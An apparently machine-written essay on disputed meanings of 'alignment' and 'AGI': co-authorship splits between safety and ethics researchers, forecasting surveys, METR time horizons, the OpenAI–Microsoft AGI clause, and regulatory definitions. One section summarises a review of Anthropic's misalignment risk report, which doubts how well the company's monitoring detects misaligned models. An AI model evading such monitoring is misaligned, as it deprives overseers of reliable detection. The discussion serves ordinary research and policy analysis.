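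They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. If safety and ethics authors had chosen collaborators regardless of field, the figure would have been roughly half. But 83.1% overstates the divide. Combining the separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) gives exactly 83.1% if one ignores every collaboration with a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network.

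Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the network's overall structure. The distances between authors are better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

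None of this shows that rival definitions caused the split. Researchers with different training, conferences and funding would tend to write with their own colleagues even if they all defined alignment identically. The split could also have caused the differences in definition, because groups that seldom work together have little reason to keep their vocabulary consistent. And since the study sorted people by keywords, its two categories were bound to differ in vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller themselves think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

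A citation study would show who draws on whose work, which co-authorship can't. But the cause would be just as uncertain, because people mostly cite work on their own topic.

### What would help?

The two papers make opposite recommendations to conferences. Jha and colleagues want separate submission tracks for different kinds of alignment research, with matching reviewers. Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks, mixed review panels and shared benchmarks. One such benchmark might test whether a model both resists jailbreaks (prompts that bypass its safeguards) and treats demographic groups fairly. Jha and colleagues call such plans premature, since a map of collaborations can't show whether the ideals behind the research conflict.

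The better recommendation depends on the kind of disagreement. If researchers are contesting a standard, Gallie's hope that rivals improve each other's work is a reason to put them on the same panel. If they only share a word, specialists will probably write more useful reviews, since an expert on scheming can add little to a panel on image captioning.

The other remedies in *Position* would be less demanding. Researchers should say what they are trying to align and how they measure it. Those who study takeover have no superhuman system to experiment on, so they use current models as a proxy, and they should name the proxy. "Preference alignment", for example, would describe work that treats a model as having preferences. A critic could then dispute that assumption without rejecting the whole concern about takeover.

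Researchers who study social harm should likewise say whether a harm comes from biased training data or from the people using the system. Better data could make facial recognition more accurate on darker-skinned faces, but it wouldn't stop police from misusing it. Jha and colleagues also ask researchers to be open about how much speculation they accept, and not to treat a policy goal, such as protecting human work, as the definition of a scientific field.

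Their last recommendation is to explain the differences to policymakers. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but Jha and colleagues point out that its discussion of auditing doesn't distinguish between the three ideals. Testing a model for demographic bias and testing whether it can copy itself without human help require quite different methods, and an official who asks for an "alignment audit" might get the wrong kind. Jha and colleagues don't give an example of this happening.

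One objection is that the ideals mostly converge in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several of them. Filtering harmful material out of training data could reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover with little loss of performance, and outside evaluations of models could help in similar ways. But Jha and colleagues reply that evaluations vary so much in subject and method that people may still test for the wrong thing, and that anyone who claims broad convergence needs to argue for it. That demand is fair, but it applies to them too, because they show that the ideals can conflict without showing how often they do. A few conflicts wouldn't prevent researchers from cooperating on everything else.

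### A disagreement about evidence

Some disputes about alignment have little to do with the meaning of the word. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July 2026. The report defines its terms and then makes several claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely.

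Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

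The reasons matter because limited capability stops being a protection once models improve. But the two sides could argue about this without first agreeing on what "misalignment" means, and more sensitive tests or better monitoring could narrow their disagreement. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

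Their shared meaning also depends on a shared concern with catastrophe. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) question whether AI can be aligned with human values at all, because nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model. The harms they consider include toxic speech and false statements, which a model may still cause even if it is found to pose little catastrophic risk.

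## Have disputed definitions hampered forecasting and regulation?

Disputed definitions have caused the clearest trouble where money or legal duties depended on a single word. Their effect on forecasting is harder to find. Aguilera Briones points out that people define AGI for different purposes, which is a reason to expect some such difference. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness. Forecasters need a definition tied to a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor public standard. Someone who wants early warning of danger needs a definition that triggers action in time, and can accept false alarms. Someone who must give a binding yes-or-no verdict can't accept false alarms, and needs a definition that independent judges would apply the same way.

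This is an argument about what definitions need to do. Whether vague ones have actually done any harm is a separate question.

### Two forecasts, 69 years apart

The best-known evidence from forecasting comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The forecasts are three years old and a poor guide to the future, but they contain a puzzle about definitions.

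Some respondents were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups were told to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

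The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing every occupation only by 2116. (Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so neither year is a typical respondent's answer.) Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Earlier surveys had similar gaps. The 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the automation of every occupation 122 years away, against about 45 for every task, and the 2022 survey had a similar difference.

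Differences of interpretation could explain some of this. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may take full automation to require that employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Their other suggestions don't concern meaning. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People also answered the question about full automation after estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last automated. Having just thought of a job that is hard to automate might make full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right.

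The survey also shows that forecasts can differ greatly even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. This effect doesn't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, since Grace and colleagues used both formats for both questions.

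Respondents may not have paid close attention to the wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with a looser definition, which required machines to accomplish only "every or almost every task" that humans can currently do. An easier standard should produce an earlier date, but the 50% forecast was 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which used stricter wording. The comparison is rough because the surveys took place in different years with different samples.

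So the gap is weak evidence that contested meaning has hampered forecasting. The survey's respondents weren't arguing about the proper use of a word, as Gallie's disputants do. Even with a fixed definition, 46% of those who answered a question about their peers thought they disagreed "a moderate amount" with the typical researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, and another 10% said "a lot". The combined forecast for it also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 under the same definition. The obvious explanation is that researchers had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4.

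### Measuring progress without the word

A forecaster can also avoid the word "AGI" and follow a measurable trend, which is similar to Toner's advice to name specific milestones. The most influential such trend is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks mostly involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

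People can use these figures without deciding whether a model is generally intelligent, but the figures depend on which tasks are chosen. When METR (2026) revised its task pool in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks were an improvement, but acknowledged that they slightly changed what it was estimating and that the revision had shown how important it was to define the range of tasks it wanted to measure.

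The human task times used in the measure are uncertain too, but METR treats the average time of people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that equals little more than four months of progress at METR's rate. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that could affect the doubling time as well.

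A more serious objection is that these may be the wrong tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's work with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that real research is much messier than benchmarks. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean that internal use lags behind the extrapolations by about a year and a half. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons between June and October, which would mean the lag is growing.

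A precise definition of the time horizon hasn't prevented a dispute about what to measure. But this dispute is easier to make progress on than the one over AGI, because both sides can say which tasks they mean and accept that the two sets of figures describe different work. The remaining question is which set better predicts the effect of AI on real research, and further data should help to answer it.

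### The AGI clause

In the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a binding decision depends on the meaning of "AGI". The standard in OpenAI's 2018 charter, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", is precise enough for a statement of purpose. The charter also says that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements.

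In 2019 the two companies put nearly the same definition into a contract. It became public as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Under the deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A contract with these consequences needs to settle which work is economically valuable and how much of it counts as "most", though a mission statement can leave both open. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also points out that it is unclear whether anyone could test such a definition without first using the system in the real economy.

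OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some Microsoft executives had considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but that Microsoft accepted it because the company was so far behind on AI. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming, however, is only a small part of economically valuable work.

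A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI's systems would count as AGI only when they had the ability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people, so profit alone would not have been enough. Applying the test would still have required a prediction, because it was based on the *ability* to generate $100 billion rather than on profits already earned. The test also made the verdict depend on prices and competition, which have little to do with what a system can do.

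The clause may also have discouraged research on definitions. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had nearly finished a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). They said people inside the company cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold the paper back, because specific claims about future capabilities could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. If so, OpenAI had a reason to keep the definition ambiguous, because the ambiguity helped it in negotiations.

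In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI 2025). The verdict would matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The technology writer M.G. Siegler wondered who would sit on the panel, and how it could define AGI when nobody else could. A panel can at least produce a decision that both sides have agreed to accept, as a court does, even if its members never agree on what "AGI" means in general.

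In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement on Microsoft's blog that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. They then rewrote the deal. Under the terms of 27 April, published by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026), the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

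The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. Another news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, more cautiously called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause. The inference is sound for the payments but less certain for the rights to research methods, because the companies didn't announce what would happen to those rights. When OpenAI's president suggested in September that AGI had arrived, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

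The disputed definition of AGI worried Microsoft and gave both partners something to renegotiate, but it didn't stop Microsoft from investing more than $13 billion. A vague clause may even have helped the companies reach a deal in 2019 by postponing a disagreement about something that then seemed remote. The dispute also isn't a good example of Gallie's kind of contest, because the companies had signed the same definition and were quarrelling over money and control. They could therefore end most of the quarrel by replacing the word "AGI" with dates and a cap.

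### What counts as an automated decision system?

Regulators can't usually replace a disputed word with a date, because their rules have to pick out the systems that might do harm. In 2017, for example, New York City's council created a task force to address the city's growing use of AI. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes how the task force got stuck on the scope of "automated decision systems". At one hearing, a city agency argued that the proposed definition was so broad that it might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal from addressing the city's use of such systems to defining which of them should be subject to oversight.

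This is the clearest case of a definition hampering regulation, though the definition may not have been the whole cause. A city agency that calls a definition too broad may sincerely want a workable rule, or it may want to avoid oversight of its own systems. Either way, the disagreement is more like the one over "torture" than a misunderstanding, because the parties could have distinguished spreadsheets from machine learning and still disagreed about which the city should supervise.

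Bad definitions are common elsewhere. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel examined 100 definitions from the laws, national strategies and international agreements of 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used a definition that would cover a cheap calculator, or even a sundial, and another third didn't define AI at all. Weitzel argues that lawmakers can't regulate a technology unless they can say what it is.

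Regulation does not always seem to need a precise definition of AI. O'Shaughnessy points to an influential UNESCO document that deliberately avoids one and focuses on the effects of AI, and he thinks rules on liability for harm can sometimes do the same. He also defends broad definitions. A definition that covered only complex modern systems would have excluded the algorithm British regulators used to assign school grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm used decades-old statistical methods, but the resulting outcry led senior civil servants to resign.

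Precise definitions can also cause problems, because they go out of date. An influential definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred to systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which arguably left out programs that generate pictures or text. The drafters of the EU's AI Act had to add "content". Definitions that compare AI with human intelligence date less quickly, but they give companies little idea of whether the law applies to them. O'Shaughnessy proposes that legislators write a broad definition and let agencies, which can act faster, fill in the technical detail. People could then keep arguing about scope after the law is in force, which New York's task force never managed.

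### Drawing the line by computing power

Laws aimed at the most powerful models mostly avoid defining intelligence. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. METR's guide for staff at AI companies also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as covering frontier developers.

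Aguilera Briones maintains that regulatory triggers that depend on AGI can't work until someone defines the term. The European and Californian thresholds are based on a count of computing operations, so developers know before release roughly where a model stands. Philosophers can agree on that count even if they disagree about whether the model is intelligent.

People may still disagree about whether a computing-power threshold is in the right place. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, since better training methods can make a smaller model more capable, and some large models may be harmless. The EU's law allows for both kinds of error. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it or change the threshold. California's law requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year.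 The dispute about capability and risk that the threshold seemed to avoid therefore continues over exceptions and revisions. But it is more manageable, because people can compromise on a number, and a regulator who thinks false alarms do little harm can set it lower.

No threshold of this kind would have covered the British grading algorithm, which needed very little computing power. The EU deals with such cases by regulating uses, and its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating students. But the list applies only to AI systems, so a school authority with a simple enough formula could argue that the formula wasn't AI. New York's task force had much the same argument about spreadsheets.
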